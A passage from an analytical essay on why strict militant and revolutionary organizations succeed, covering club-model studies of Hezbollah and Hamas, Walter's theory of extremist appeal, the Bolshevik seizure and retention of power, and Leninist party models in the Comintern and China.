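| Group | Suicide attacks | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah | 44 | 17.3 |
| Hamas | 63 | 7.2 |
| Palestinian Islamic Jihad | 37 | 4.0 |
| Al-Aqsa Martyrs | not given here | 2.8 |

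Berman and Laitin think willing suicide attackers are fairly easy to find, but loyal planners, drivers and bomb-makers who won't sell the plan are harder to find. Groups use suicide attacks mainly against well-defended targets, where an ordinary attacker would probably be caught and could identify the others when questioned. Hamas relied on conventional attacks against the Palestinian Authority's weak forces in Gaza in June 2007, and won quickly.

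Palestinian Islamic Jihad is the most useful comparison, because its theology is close to that of Hamas but it ran almost no social services. It was much less deadly than Hamas, as the club model predicts. But the model also predicts that it would use suicide attacks for a smaller share of its attacks, and the share was the same for both groups, at 35 percent. Berman and Laitin accept that theology and indoctrination may have played a part in this.

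The comparison rests on only two strong clubs, and a few very deadly attacks can dominate an average. Hezbollah's bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983 killed 241 people. Both groups also had generous foreign backers. Iran spent more than a hundred million dollars a year on institutions affiliated with Hezbollah in the mid-1980s, which could pay for training and explosives as well as hospitals. Berman and Laitin argued that size alone did not explain why the two groups were deadlier, because Fatah, the large secular Palestinian party, should then have been deadlier than Hamas, but this argument does not rule out the effect of money.

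Another problem is that the test measured the services a group provided, not how strict it was. It supports the idea that members stay loyal to a group that looks after their families, but it is much weaker evidence that harsh demands made them loyal.

Berman and Laitin mention the Jewish Underground, a terrorist organization of zealous Orthodox settlers in the West Bank in the early 1980s. It had an apocalyptic theology but provided few services, and Israeli intelligence easily infiltrated it and shut it down.

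### Loyalty that has no price

The club model assumes that any member would betray the group for a large enough reward, so the group must make loyalty worth more to him than anything an outsider will offer. Some researchers, including the anthropologists Scott Atran and Harvey Whitehouse and the psychologist Ángel Gómez, instead explain extreme loyalty through sacred values and identity fusion. A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for any amount of money or comfort. Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a threat to the group feels like a threat to oneself. In their account, a fighter who is fused with his comrades does not decide whether to betray them by comparing the value of the convoy with his share of the toll.

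Evidence on suicide attackers fits parts of this account. The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari interviewed Palestinians who had failed in suicide attacks, and their families. According to Berman and Laitin, he found the attackers psychologically healthy, and none named religiosity or rewards in the afterlife as the main motive. The Tamil Tigers, who carried out more suicide attacks than anyone else in the 1980s, were nominally atheists. Berman and Laitin suspect that attackers are moved less by hope of paradise than by altruism toward family or compatriots, combined with an exaggerated idea of how much one attack can achieve. They also mention the economist Ronald Wintrobe's proposal that some people trade their autonomy for solidarity with a group, an idea close to fusion.

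Interviews with people who survived suicide missions are limited evidence, because survivors may differ from those who completed their missions and may not know or admit why they volunteered.

The economic and psychological accounts also differ over what hardship does. In the club model, a harsh initiation reveals which recruits were already committed. In the psychological account, hardship creates the bond, so it could work even on conscripts, whom an initiation can't screen because they aren't free to leave. Both could be true of the same militia, which might screen its volunteers first and then bond them so closely that they no longer think about leaving. The difference matters to the group's rivals, because better jobs and amnesties can tempt members who are weighing their options but may have no effect on members who no longer consider leaving.

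### Why moderates might back extremists

A movement that wants to govern needs loyal members, but it also needs help from people who do not share its beliefs. Walter extends the argument to these outsiders.

In her theory, the threat of excommunication costs a movement as little as the promise of paradise, and it follows a deserter even if he changes sides. (Merari's interviews are a reason to doubt how much the promise achieves.)

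An extreme ideology also screens recruits well because the burden falls on them rather than on the group. Training camps use up the group's money and instructors, and making recruits commit an atrocity proves their commitment but turns the local population against the group. Armed Salafist groups require recruits to renounce friends and family who disagree and to accept harsh punishments for small lapses. Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, also sent new recruits straight to the front line to test them.

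In Walter's theory, people who fear that rebel leaders will turn corrupt in office may trust an extremist more, because he has accepted a demanding way of life and because the true believers around him might punish him for backsliding. Walter cites Osama bin Laden, whose Salafism restricted how he could live and spend. Extremist movements may also bring their own courts and judges, which appeal to people living amid disorder.

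A citizen can prefer the extremists even if she likes the moderates' programme better, because she may trust the extremists more to keep their word. Suppose the moderates' programme would be worth 10 to her and the extremists' only 5, but she thinks the moderates have a 20 percent chance of keeping their word and the extremists a 60 percent chance. The expected value to her is 2 for the moderates and 3 for the extremists. If the extremists are winning, supporting them is also safer.

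Walter notes that the Islamic State's foot soldiers were largely ignorant of Salafi doctrine, and that in a Pew survey 99 percent of Muslims in Lebanon had an unfavourable view of the group. The recruits' ignorance is a bigger problem for the theory that belief holds such an army together than for the club model, since a man can cut himself off from his family and former life without understanding the theology. But recruits who joined for pay or protection, or because the group was winning, may have passed no real test of commitment.

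Walter argues both that leaders may adopt extreme ideas without believing them and that followers read extreme ideas as a sign of sincerity. Both can be true only if the life an ideology demands is considerably harder for a cynic than for a believer. Otherwise cynics would imitate believers until extreme ideas no longer showed sincerity. A cynic can easily endorse a manifesto, but might find it too hard to follow strict personal rules for many years.

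Walter expects extremism to help a faction under three conditions: many factions compete for the same supporters, people know little about the factions' leaders, and institutions are too weak to restrain whoever wins. She contrasts Sunni rebels in Iraq and Syria with Shia factions there, which were fewer, had local roots and moved less toward extremism. That fits her theory, though it is one comparison within the wars the theory was built to explain. The Syrian group Ahrar al-Sham fits less well. Walter acknowledges in a footnote that observers rated it above both the Islamic State and Jabhat al-Nusra in size, sophistication and political influence, even though it alternated between Salafist and more moderate positions.

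She lists other explanations for the jihadists' success, including Gulf money, al-Qaeda's existing network and a greater willingness to be brutal, and thinks some almost certainly contributed. Her article offers a framework for future tests but does not test these explanations against one another.

Walter's theory is narrower than the general claim about fanatical minorities. She confined it to violent religious groups in civil wars, and expressly left out Hitler's use of Nazism and peaceful sects such as the Amish. She thought it might extend to other struggles fought amid rapid change and weak enforcement. Secular movements, however, cannot threaten deserters with damnation. Walter suggests that nationalists may instead offer lasting fame as a hero. A revolutionary party would need its own substitutes.

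### Strictness, size and success

Strict demands make a group more loyal but smaller. In the worked case, the dress code cut the membership from 100 to 50. This trade-off suits a group guarding a road or hiding a bomb-maker, where one traitor does more harm than many extra members do good. It may not suit a group trying to win an election or police a country. *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (2014), a blog post, adds that excessive demands can drive away all current and future members, and that churches can be strict about the wrong things.

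Militant leaders can try to escape this by making different demands of different people. According to Walter, the Islamic State enforced its rules inconsistently and often became more lenient toward locals when its support declined. But followers attracted by a strict core's early victories are less reliable than the core and have little reason to stay once the group begins to lose.

Success can also cause strictness, which makes the famous cases hard to interpret. Berman observes that both Hamas and the Taliban became stricter as they gained power. One reason follows from his model. If a foreign sponsor doubles the value of the help in the mutual-aid example, a fully committed group gives each member 20. The dress code, a burden of 11 to a casual member, no longer keeps him out, because he would still gain 9. To exclude him, the group has to demand something that places a burden of more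 than 20 on him.

Berman's example of this effect comes from peaceful communities of ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel. Within two decades, the time men there spent in full-time religious study rose by more than ten years, which he attributes to subsidies. A movement that has captured a state, a drug trade or a rich patron has much more to share out than a seminary does, and should attract many more opportunists. So the extreme demands a movement makes at the height of its power may be a response to its victory, and only the demands it made beforehand can help explain how it won.

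## Russia: the Bolsheviks, 1917–1921

The Bolsheviks are the best-known example of a strict party that took over a state. They are also a good test of whether strictness came before victory, because fifteen years before they took power, their leader, Vladimir Lenin, had set out how a revolutionary party should work.

### What Lenin proposed in 1902

Russia's Marxists, who then called themselves Social Democrats, worked illegally under the tsar. Some of them wanted to concentrate on wages and working conditions. Lenin (1902) argued in *What Is to Be Done?* that this would never lead to revolution, because workers left to themselves would see the need for trade unions but not for socialism. He wanted trade unions to be as broad and public as possible, with a separate, small and secret organization made up mainly of professional revolutionaries.

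"Give us an organisation of revolutionaries," Lenin wrote, "and we shall overturn the whole of Russia!" He preferred a trained core surrounded by loose groups that kept no list of members, mainly because of the police. Other socialists had drafted rules for a workers' organization with elected factory committees, regular dues and monthly accounts. Lenin replied that the police would confiscate the money and arrest the best people. He thought a dozen experienced revolutionaries could prepare the leaflets, draw up plans and appoint local leaders. The harder they were to catch, the greater the number of ordinary people who could safely join the movement around them.

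This is the model of the vanguard party, in which disciplined, committed revolutionaries lead a much larger class. It resembles Berman's argument about militias, since one informer can ruin a secret operation for everyone. But Lenin asked above all for skill in evading the police, which even his own faction sometimes lacked. Roman Malinovsky, who led the Bolshevik deputies in the Russian parliament before the First World War, was a paid police agent.

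Many of Lenin's admirers and enemies have read his pamphlet *What Is to Be Done?* as the founding plan of an authoritarian party. The historian Lars Lih (2005) rejected this reading in *Lenin Rediscovered*. He thinks Lenin's model was the German Social Democratic Party, a legal mass party with hundreds of publications and its own choirs and cycling clubs, and that Lenin wanted to get as close to it as the tsar's police would allow. In *Scotching the myths about Lenin's 'What is to be done'*, Lih (2010) added that the underground's word *konspiratsiia* meant the rules for avoiding arrest, which helped revolutionaries spread ideas widely. He denied that Lenin wanted to admit only professional revolutionaries to the party, or that the pamphlet called for a high degree of centralization.

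Lih has critics too. *Hegemony and Intervention*, a study of Alan Shandro's work on Lenin, objects that Lih replaced one myth with another, in which Lenin had hardly any ideas of his own. *Lenin Rediscovered?* (2010) points out that Lenin's Russian opponents were also trying to apply German lessons, so those lessons can't explain what set him apart. Lenin did insist on restricting the secret core, and he expected other socialists to call his views undemocratic.

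Lih also observes that the whole Russian underground adopted the idea of the professional revolutionary. That included the Mensheviks, the Marxists who split from Lenin in 1903 after a quarrel over membership rules, and the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), the main peasant party. If these rival parties had professional revolutionaries too, having them was not enough to win in 1917.

### A small party becomes a large one

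The Bolsheviks did not overthrow the tsar. In February 1917 (by the Russian calendar, then thirteen days behind the Western one), strikes and food protests in Petrograd, the capital, grew into a mutiny of the garrison. Six of the seven front commanders sent telegrams demanding that Nicholas II abdicate, according to Christopher Read's *Revolutions (Russian Empire)* (2014). Liberal politicians then formed a Provisional Government. Workers and soldiers elected councils called soviets, and the Petrograd Soviet became the national focus of the left.

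At the beginning of 1917 the Bolsheviks had about 24,000 members. Once the party was legal, it recruited as many people as it could, and its leaders apparently never debated whether to give up selective admission. Yakov Sverdlov, its chief organizer, reported 80,000 members in April and 200,000 later in the year, about 41,000 of them in Petrograd. Party statisticians afterwards reduced the April figure to 46,000.

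Estimates for October vary even more. A week before the seizure, Sverdlov told the Central Committee that the party had 400,000 members, while he was supporting Lenin's case for immediate action. Four months later he said 300,000. A Soviet article that the US State Department summarized in 1947 gave 240,000, and the historian Lewis Siegelbaum, in *Communist Party Building*, gives 250,000 to 300,000. The party's statisticians later put membership in January 1918 at only 115,000. Local branches kept poor records, some had not fully separated from the Mensheviks, and many people signed up and did nothing more.

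On any of these figures, members made up well under 1 percent of a population of roughly 150 million. But by October most of them had joined after the party emerged from underground. If the party had 300,000 members by then, the 24,000 veterans were at most 8 percent of them. In the club model's terms, the Bolsheviks had stopped screening recruits some months before they took power.

### July and August 1917

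The new members brought the party closer to the mood of the factories and barracks, and made it harder to control. In early July the army tried to move radical units out of Petrograd. Armed soldiers, workers and sailors from the nearby Kronstadt naval base took to the streets, and for a couple of days the government was at their mercy. Read thinks it survived only because every left-wing party, including the Bolsheviks, refused to lead an attempt to overthrow it.

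The historian Alexander Rabinowitch found that the Bolshevik Military Organization and some of the party's Petrograd leaders encouraged the July 1917 rising, while the Central Committee opposed it. Lenin feared that peasants and front-line soldiers would not accept a seizure of power. After the rising failed, the government closed Bolshevik newspapers, jailed many of the party's leaders and accused Lenin of being a German agent. He fled to the countryside and then to Finland.

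The charge that the Bolsheviks took German money has persisted. *Condition of the Bolshevik Party*, an internal report from the months after the seizure, put the Central Committee's funds at about 650,000 rubles and attributed all of it to members' dues and party newspapers. This does not settle the matter, since the party would not have disclosed a German subsidy. According to the same report, the party had only one newspaper in Petrograd in the summer, *Pravda*, which appeared irregularly and was sometimes mailed hidden inside rival papers. By October, *Pravda*'s circulation had reached 220,000.

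An attempted coup from the right rescued the Bolsheviks. In late August General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander-in-chief, moved troops towards Petrograd. Alexander Kerensky, the prime minister, had been cooperating with him but came to believe that Kornilov meant to replace the government. Kerensky ordered Kornilov's arrest and asked the Soviet for help. The Soviet's supporters received arms, and its jailed leaders were released. Delegates met Kornilov's soldiers and persuaded them to stop.

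Kerensky had now lost the support of both sides. As Read explains, officers hated him for betraying Kornilov, and the Soviet distrusted him for having worked with Kornilov. The Bolsheviks had helped to organize the defence of the capital, and their popularity soared. They soon won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets.

### The seizure of power

In mid-September Lenin wrote from hiding to demand an immediate seizure of power. The Central Committee dismissed his letters. Rabinowitch thinks an attempt then would have ended in a worse defeat than July. He also points out that Lenin had wanted to give up on the soviets after July, which would have deprived the party of the institutions through which it later took power. In his view, the party benefited both times from disobeying Lenin.

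On 10 October Lenin attended a secret meeting of the Central Committee and won a vote of ten to two for armed insurrection. The party had planned to decide its course at a party congress a week later, but that congress never met. Little happened after the vote. Local leaders reported that the party was not ready to fight, and that workers and soldiers would not rise before the national congress of soviets, due on 25 October.

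The Bolsheviks adopted a slower plan that looked defensive. The government had announced it would send most of the Petrograd garrison to the front. The Petrograd Soviet had set up a Military Revolutionary Committee, which they dominated, to monitor troop movements. Between 21 and 24 October this committee took control of most units in the city, claiming to protect the revolution from another Kornilov. When Kerensky tried to stop it on the 24th, its forces responded and isolated his ministers in the Winter Palace. Before dawn on the 25th Lenin arrived and pressed for an open attack. By the following night the committee had arrested the ministers.

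Leon Trotsky, who directed much of the Petrograd uprising as head of the city's Soviet, later estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 people at most took an active part. That would be about 5 percent of the city's roughly 600,000 workers and soldiers. Only a few thousand cadets, Cossacks and women soldiers defended the Winter Palace at the start, and many drifted away before the end. In Moscow, where the government's defenders resisted more strongly, the fighting lasted about a week.

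The garrison outnumbered the attackers many times over, but its soldiers had little reason to save Kerensky. They would go to the trenches if he won, but could stay in barracks and expect an early peace if he lost. Doing nothing was also much safer than fighting the armed workers and sailors. This fits Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton's emphasis on personal gains and losses. Free-riding, which usually protects a government from its opponents, had left this one without defenders.

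### Coup or popular revolution

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, argued in *The Russian Revolution* (1990) that October was a coup by a small, disciplined party that used the slogan of soviet power to hide that it was taking power for itself. Rabinowitch grew up among Russian émigrés who believed something similar, and changed his mind when he read the party's records. In Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017), he noted that Soviet historians also credited the victory to a highly disciplined, brilliantly led party, though they thought the masses supported it.

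Rabinowitch agrees with the Soviet historians that the Bolsheviks had popular support, but he disagrees with both sides about how disciplined the party was. He describes a fairly open and decentralized party that tolerated deep disagreements and listened to workers and soldiers. In his account, it won because workers, soldiers and sailors wanted what it promised: immediate peace, land for the peasants, bread, and government by the soviets until an elected Constituent Assembly could meet.

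Yet some of the best evidence for Pipes comes from Rabinowitch's own research. Most delegates arriving for the congress of soviets were ready to back a government of several socialist parties. Rabinowitch concludes that Lenin insisted on seizing power before the congress opened to prevent such a coalition. The Mensheviks and most SRs walked out in protest, and even the Left SRs, the Bolsheviks' closest allies, refused at first to join the new government, so Lenin headed an all-Bolshevik cabinet.

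So the two historians are partly explaining different events. The fall of the Provisional Government had wide support in Petrograd, and it might well have happened at the congress that week without Lenin. One-party rule had much less support, and a few people brought it about within hours. A coalition might have collapsed anyway, because the Mensheviks and the more moderate SRs wanted a broad democratic government and thought a socialist revolution in Russia was premature. But Isaiah Berlin's emphasis on Lenin personally seems right here, because most Bolshevik leaders would probably have waited for the congress, and several were willing to share power afterwards.

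### The vote for the Constituent Assembly

Three weeks after the Bolsheviks seized power, Russia began voting for the Constituent Assembly in its freest election until the end of the Soviet Union. The election offers a rough test of both accounts. The Bolsheviks should have done badly everywhere if they were a sect without a following, but well in the cities and the army if they had won over the urban lower classes, however the villages voted.

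The Bolsheviks received about a quarter of the votes, around ten million, in the November 1917 election to the Constituent Assembly. The Socialist Revolutionaries won with roughly 40 percent, or more including their Ukrainian sister party. But the Bolsheviks came first in Petrograd and Moscow with nearly half the vote, and they did even better in the cities' garrisons.

In a 1919 article, Lenin made one of the earliest statistical analyses of the results, including a breakdown of the army vote by front. The Bolsheviks had about two thirds of the vote on the Western Front and well over half on the Northern Front, the two closest to Moscow and Petrograd, but only about 15 percent on the Romanian Front, far to the south. Lenin concluded that his party, though a minority in the country, had overwhelming strength at the decisive places at the decisive time. Kuran makes the same point in his remark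 about the lieutenant in the capital and the distant peasant.

The American historian Oliver Radkey, who later compiled the returns in detail, found a similar pattern and linked it to how close voters were to the big cities and their agitators. His explanation is plausible, but the vote totals can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of circumstances. Places near the capitals also had more factories, more garrison troops and more newspapers of every kind, and soldiers' experiences of the war differed from front to front.

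The returns also do not show how many SR voters supported the party's left wing. In most districts the SRs ran a single list, drawn up before that wing broke away to work with the Bolsheviks. If half of all SR voters preferred the left wing, the Bolsheviks and Left SRs, who governed together from December, would have had about 44 percent of the vote (24 + 20), still not a majority but much more than a quarter.

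Whether the Bolsheviks were a small minority therefore depends on whom one counts. Party members made up about 0.2 percent of the population, and active participants in the Petrograd rising about 0.02 percent or less, but the party won ten million votes, a quarter of those cast. Pipes is right that the country did not choose the Bolsheviks, but they had far more support than a tiny sect. Without it, a party with the same organization would probably have met much more resistance from the troops around the capital.

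### Holding power

The new government's first decrees proposed peace and approved the land seizures that peasants were already carrying out. It borrowed the land policy from the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), so peasants no longer needed an SR government to keep their new fields.

In December 1917 the Bolshevik government founded the Cheka, a political police that at first dealt with striking officials, speculators and suspected plotters. After gunmen killed the head of the Petrograd Cheka and badly wounded Lenin on the same day in August 1918, the Cheka took hostages and shot prisoners in large numbers, a campaign the government openly called the Red Terror. The campaign increased the personal risk of open opposition, which is one of the factors in Tullock's calculation.

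The Constituent Assembly met once, on 5 January 1918. Troops fired on a crowd demonstrating in its support, killing several people. Early the next morning the guards told the deputies to go home, and the government did not let them return. Hardly anyone fought for the Assembly. Most SR voters lived in scattered villages and had already received the land.

Lenin wanted to accept almost any peace terms from Germany, because the old army had dissolved and German troops were advancing on Petrograd. Many of his colleagues, known as the Left Communists, wanted a revolutionary war instead. Lenin prevailed after threatening to resign, and in March 1918 the government signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, which gave up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic lands, with about a third of the empire's people. The Left SRs quit the government in protest. Lenin had gambled that a revolution in Germany would save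 Russia, but the treaty lapsed eight months later because the Allies defeated Germany in the west, without any help from his government.

By then the civil war was under way. In June 1918 deputies from the SRs, who had won the election, set up a rival government at Samara, on the Volga, in the name of the Assembly. The Czechoslovak Legion, a force of former prisoners of war that had turned against the Bolsheviks, protected them, and the SRs had won a large majority in the region. But few peasants volunteered for their army, and many conscripts deserted. The deputies retreated eastward and joined a wider anti-Bolshevik coalition. In November, officers in Siberia overthrew it and made Admiral Alexander Kolchak dictator.

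After that the main alternative to the Bolsheviks was the Whites, armies led mostly by former tsarist generals. They had British, French and other foreign help, but they attacked from the edges of the country, far apart and at different times. The Bolsheviks held the centre, including Moscow and Petrograd, most of the arms industry and the railway hub. The Whites also alienated possible allies. They would not clearly accept the peasants' land seizures, and most of their leaders opposed independence for the non-Russian peoples on whose territory they were fighting.

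The Bolsheviks could not have won the civil war with believers alone. Trotsky built the Red Army out of conscripts, mainly peasants, and employed tens of thousands of former tsarist officers because he had few others who could command. Party commissars watched the officers, and Trotsky threatened to arrest the families of those who changed sides. Siegelbaum records that a party faction called the Military Opposition fought this policy at the 1919 party congress. Well over a million men deserted or evaded service that year, though many later returned. Committed Bolsheviks were a small minority in a huge, unreliable army, and they mattered most because they kept the other soldiers and officers under control.

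The Bolsheviks also used force to feed that army and the cities. Armed squads took grain from the villages, often without leaving enough for the next sowing. Peasants resisted, but while the Whites were still fighting, many saw the Bolsheviks as the lesser evil because a White victory might bring back the landlords. After the last large White army left Crimea in November 1920, that threat was gone and peasant revolts spread, most seriously in Tambov province.

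In March 1921 the sailors of Kronstadt, whose base had supplied fighters in 1917, rebelled. They demanded free elections to the soviets, freedom of speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, and an end to the grain seizures. The Bolsheviks had come to power on similar promises. The Red Army crossed the frozen sea and took the fortress after heavy losses. Meanwhile the party's Tenth Congress replaced requisitioning with a fixed tax, which gave peasants some of what the rebels wanted, but it did not concede free elections. The congress also banned organized factions within the party and allowed the leadership to expel members who formed them.

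### Did discipline win the civil war, or the war create discipline?

The party had changed greatly between ignoring Lenin's letters and passing this ban. In October 1917 two members of the Central Committee, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, openly opposed the insurrection. Lenin was furious, but Siegelbaum notes that neither was punished. By 1921 party committees throughout the country were run by secretaries appointed on the recommendation of higher party bodies, and a small Political Bureau made the urgent decisions.

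Rabinowitch attributes the change mainly to the emergencies of the first years, when the Bolsheviks were chiefly concerned with survival. He found no plan for how they would govern and no authoritarian legacy in the party of 1917. His explanation fits the order of events better than the older view that Lenin had already built a party for authoritarian rule in 1902.

Explaining Bolshevik rule as a response to wartime emergencies understates Lenin's responsibility. Several of the emergencies followed from his own decisions, such as excluding other socialists from power and taking the peasants' grain by force. The Bolsheviks set up the Cheka and closed the Constituent Assembly before the main fighting of the civil war. They banned factions within the party after the Whites had lost, and kept the ban when the revolts were over. War explains why so many Bolsheviks accepted strict central control,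 but not why the leaders who benefited from that control never gave it up.

War also changed who belonged to the party. By Siegelbaum's figures, membership fell to perhaps 150,000 by August 1919, through deaths, disillusionment and a purge of deserters and passive members, then rose to as many as 600,000 by March 1920. During the worst months a party card offered little and could get its owner shot if the Whites arrived, so danger helped screen out uncommitted members, as strict rules do in the club model. Recruits who joined as the Bolsheviks were winning faced much less of this screening.

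Discipline still helped the Bolsheviks in October because they had more of it than their rivals, though they fell short of Lenin's ideal. They quarrelled, but they stayed in one party and most of them eventually acted together. The SRs had far more voters but split in two. The Mensheviks were divided over the war and over whether to sit in the government. Both parties had joined Kerensky's coalition, so the Bolsheviks were the only large party that could promise immediate peace and land without having to explain why it had not already delivered them.

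Organization therefore helped the Bolsheviks somewhat in taking power and much more in keeping it. They took power in 1917 mainly because the army had collapsed and their programme was popular. From 1918 they had to hold a country where most voters had chosen other parties, so they needed officials who would carry out unpopular orders in places where the party had little support. Communists abroad mostly copied the party in this later form, with its appointed secretaries and ban on factions, although the party that overthrew the government in 1917 had been looser.

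## The Leninist party as a model abroad, 1919–1965

In March 1919, during the Russian civil war, the Bolsheviks founded the Communist International, or Comintern, to lead communist parties in other countries. It soon attracted socialists who admired the Russian revolution but did not want to break with their moderate colleagues. At its second congress, in summer 1920, the Italian socialist Giacomo Serrati said that nobody had a "sincerometer" to measure whether applicants were sincere.

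As a substitute, the congress adopted the Twenty-one Conditions, in which the Comintern (1920) complained of becoming "rather fashionable" and set terms that half-hearted applicants would find hard to accept. A party had to call itself communist, break with prominent moderates and remove reformists from every responsible post, even if inexperienced workers had to replace them. It also had to build a secret organization alongside the legal one and spread propaganda among soldiers, illegally if necessary. In newly converted parties, at least two thirds of the central committee had to be people who had publicly supported joining before the congress met, which kept later converts in the minority.

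These terms split Europe's socialist parties. Serrati refused to expel the Italian reformists, and only about a third of his party left to form a Communist Party in January 1921. In France a majority accepted the terms. In most countries the Comintern gained a more reliable party, but that party had to compete with hostile socialists for the same workers.

### The parts of the organization

The basic unit of a communist party was the cell, a few members in the same factory, ship or street who met regularly and reported to a higher committee. Police who broke up one cell learned few names outside it, and members could see which comrades did no work. But cells depended on the people who connected them. Gu Shunzhang, who helped found the Chinese party's intelligence service, changed sides after his arrest in 1931 and exposed much of its network in Shanghai.

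The party could send its full-time officials, or cadres, wherever it needed experienced people. Moscow often funded their salaries, and an official whose pay depended on his superiors had reason to tell them what they wanted to hear.

New members often served a probation, during which they did party work but could not vote. This tested them before they learned any secrets, but it slowed recruitment just when many people wanted to join. In March 1927 the Shanghai Communists relaxed their admission rules, hoping to grow from about 4,400 members to 10,000 within a month. The Bolsheviks had done much the same in 1917.

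Probation cannot screen out people who become corrupt or lose interest later. The Twenty-one Conditions therefore required legal parties to hold periodic purges, in which members re-registered and the party dropped those it considered unsuitable. Leaders could use the same procedure against their critics. In purges in the early 1930s, the Chinese Communists killed thousands of their own members and soldiers as supposed enemy agents.

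Under democratic centralism, members could argue and vote until the party reached a decision, and then everyone had to carry it out, including those who had opposed it. Lower committees had to obey higher ones. This discipline helps a party act together, since a strike in which half the party stays at work will probably fail. But it also spreads a leader's mistake through the whole organization, and debate and voting mean little once the centre controls appointments. The Comintern demanded "iron discipline" and made its own decisions binding on every member party, so a mistake in Moscow could affect several countries at once.

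The Comintern's *Theses on Organizational Construction of the Communist Parties* (1921) added guidance on members' duties, the press, party structure and illegal work. Lenin told the next congress that the resolution was excellent but so Russian that foreigners would not understand it or be able to carry it out.

### Capturing a larger body

A small party could extend its influence through front organizations, such as youth leagues or peace committees, which admitted anyone but had communists in the important posts. It could also take over existing organizations. The American sociologist Philip Selznick, a former Trotskyist, studied this method in *The Organizational Weapon* (1952).

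Herbert Blumer's *Review of The Organizational Weapon* summarizes Selznick's argument that communists tried to gain control of unions, veterans' associations and other working parts of society more than they tried to convert the masses or storm the government. They first had to enter the target group, then neutralize rivals for its leadership, make their own position look legitimate, and finally mobilize the group for the party's purposes. A concealed cell might campaign hard for higher wages, discredit the existing officials and win their posts. Selznick called the organization behind this a "combat party". Its leaders isolated members from outside influences and forbade them to dispute the party's aims.

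In a hypothetical union branch of 1,000 members, a cell of 20 that always votes together can take control if few others attend meetings. If 60 members attend, including the cell, it needs 11 of the other 40 votes for a majority. If 400 attend, it needs 181 of the other 380. The cell can take over because most ordinary members leave it to others to attend, and it can lose control when a contested issue fills the hall.

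Capturing an organization may not give the party much power. In 1949 and 1950 the Congress of Industrial Organizations, then one of the two main American union federations, expelled eleven unions it considered communist-dominated. Rival unions then recruited many of the expelled unions' members. Workers who had accepted communists as good negotiators did not necessarily want to follow them in politics.

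Blumer admired Selznick's book but regretted that it paid so little attention to cases where the tactics failed. Selznick had relied heavily on communist writings and records of official investigations. Such sources are good evidence of what communists tried to do, but can't show how often they succeeded.

### China: two Leninist parties

The Chinese Communist Party had about fifty members at its founding congress in July 1921. The Comintern had helped create the party and soon directed it to work inside the Kuomintang, the much larger nationalist party of Sun Yat-sen. Sun wanted to reunite China, which regional warlords had divided among themselves.

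Soviet advisers also reorganized the Kuomintang on Leninist lines. Sociologist Luyang Zhou's *How the first revolution affected the second* (2024) describes how the party concentrated power in a committee modeled on the Russian Politburo and took control of the army, police and courts. Sun Yat-sen thought the Bolsheviks had won their civil war because ordinary members gave up their individual freedom. Chiang Kai-shek, who oversaw officer training, valued political commissars because they kept officers obedient.

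The alliance's armies marched north in 1926 and defeated several warlords. The Communists grew from about a thousand members in early 1925 to nearly 58,000 by April 1927, but Chiang controlled the main army. On 12 April his troops and allied gangsters attacked the Communists and their union militias in Shanghai, killing thousands, and the massacres spread to other cities.

Zhou traced what happened to 101 people who had served in the Chinese Communists' central leadership. The Kuomintang and its allies executed 38 of them between 1927 and 1931, 17 within a week of their arrest. Another 27 eventually quit, disappeared or defected. Only eight were still in the party after 1949. By contrast, of 102 leading Bolsheviks, only eight died under the tsar, two of them by execution. The tsar's police arrested these Bolsheviks about four times each on average, but they often received short sentences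 and reported 59 escapes.

Zhou blames the Soviet model for much of this difference. Tsarist judges and officials had restrained the police, whereas the reorganized Kuomintang could kill its enemies without much interference from the courts. The Chinese Communists had also learned a heroic version of 1917 that left out the Bolsheviks' retreats and compromises, so they were unprepared to hide. The Chinese leaders had fewer refuges abroad than Lenin's generation because Japan and Britain's Asian colonies now feared communism.

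The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of Soviet training. By Zhou's own count, the Kuomintang's soldiers, police and agents carried out 25 of the 38 executions, and warlords were responsible for others. One of those warlords had modelled his corps on the Soviet army, but warlords in Beijing and Sichuan also killed Communists. The Chinese Communists were also fighting a civil war, while the Bolsheviks were a small conspiracy for most of the years before 1917. Still, the Kuomintang's example shows that a rival can copy a Leninist party's methods and use them against it.

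### Survival and victory

Discipline also kept the Chinese Communists following bad instructions. The Comintern pressed for more risings, and one in Canton in December 1927 lasted only three days. According to *The Communist movement 1927–1937* (Ch'en, 1986), the party came close to extinction in that decade, and Comintern interference reduced it almost to a colony until January 1931. The effort to restore the Comintern's damaged prestige included removing one Chinese leader from his post, rebuking another in Moscow and putting a third on trial.

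The party survived in remote rural bases, where Mao Zedong and others built an army and redistributed land. There its leaders were beyond the reach of the city police, and it had time to replace the people it had lost. Few movements could lose most of their leaders in a few years and continue, which suggests that the party's organization had real value. But organization was not enough to hold the bases against a much stronger army, and in 1934 Chiang's forces drove the Communists out of their main base in the south. About 86,000 people set out on the Long March, and fewer than 10,000 reached the northwest a year later.

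Chiang might have destroyed the survivors, but in December 1936 two of his generals, who wanted to fight Japan instead, kidnapped him and forced him to negotiate. Japan began its full-scale invasion seven months later. Its armies wrecked many of Chiang's best divisions and drove his officials out of much of northern China, but lacked the men to control the villages. The Communists organized resistance there, reduced rents and recruited peasants. The party grew from about 40,000 members in 1937 to 1.2 million in 1945.

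When the civil war resumed in 1946, the Kuomintang still had the larger army and received far more aid from the United States than the Communists ever did from Moscow. But the Soviet occupation of Manchuria let the Communists acquire large stocks of Japanese weapons. Chiang sent too many troops into Manchuria and lost them. Inflation ruined his supporters in the cities, while land reform gave poor peasants a reason to support the Communists. Many Kuomintang soldiers changed sides, some in whole units. By October 1949 the Communists had about 4.5 million members, less than 1 percent of the population, and controlled most of the country.

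Both sides had copied the Russian party, so the form alone can't explain which one won. The Kuomintang was less Leninist in practice than on paper. Many of its commanders treated their armies as their own, and it had little organization in the villages, where the Communists had cells. Those cells gave the Communists an advantage, though they could build much of this organization only because Japan had removed the local authorities. After fleeing to Taiwan, Chiang reorganized the Kuomintang again, and it governed the island until 2000, for much of that time under American protection.

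### Hungary and Germany

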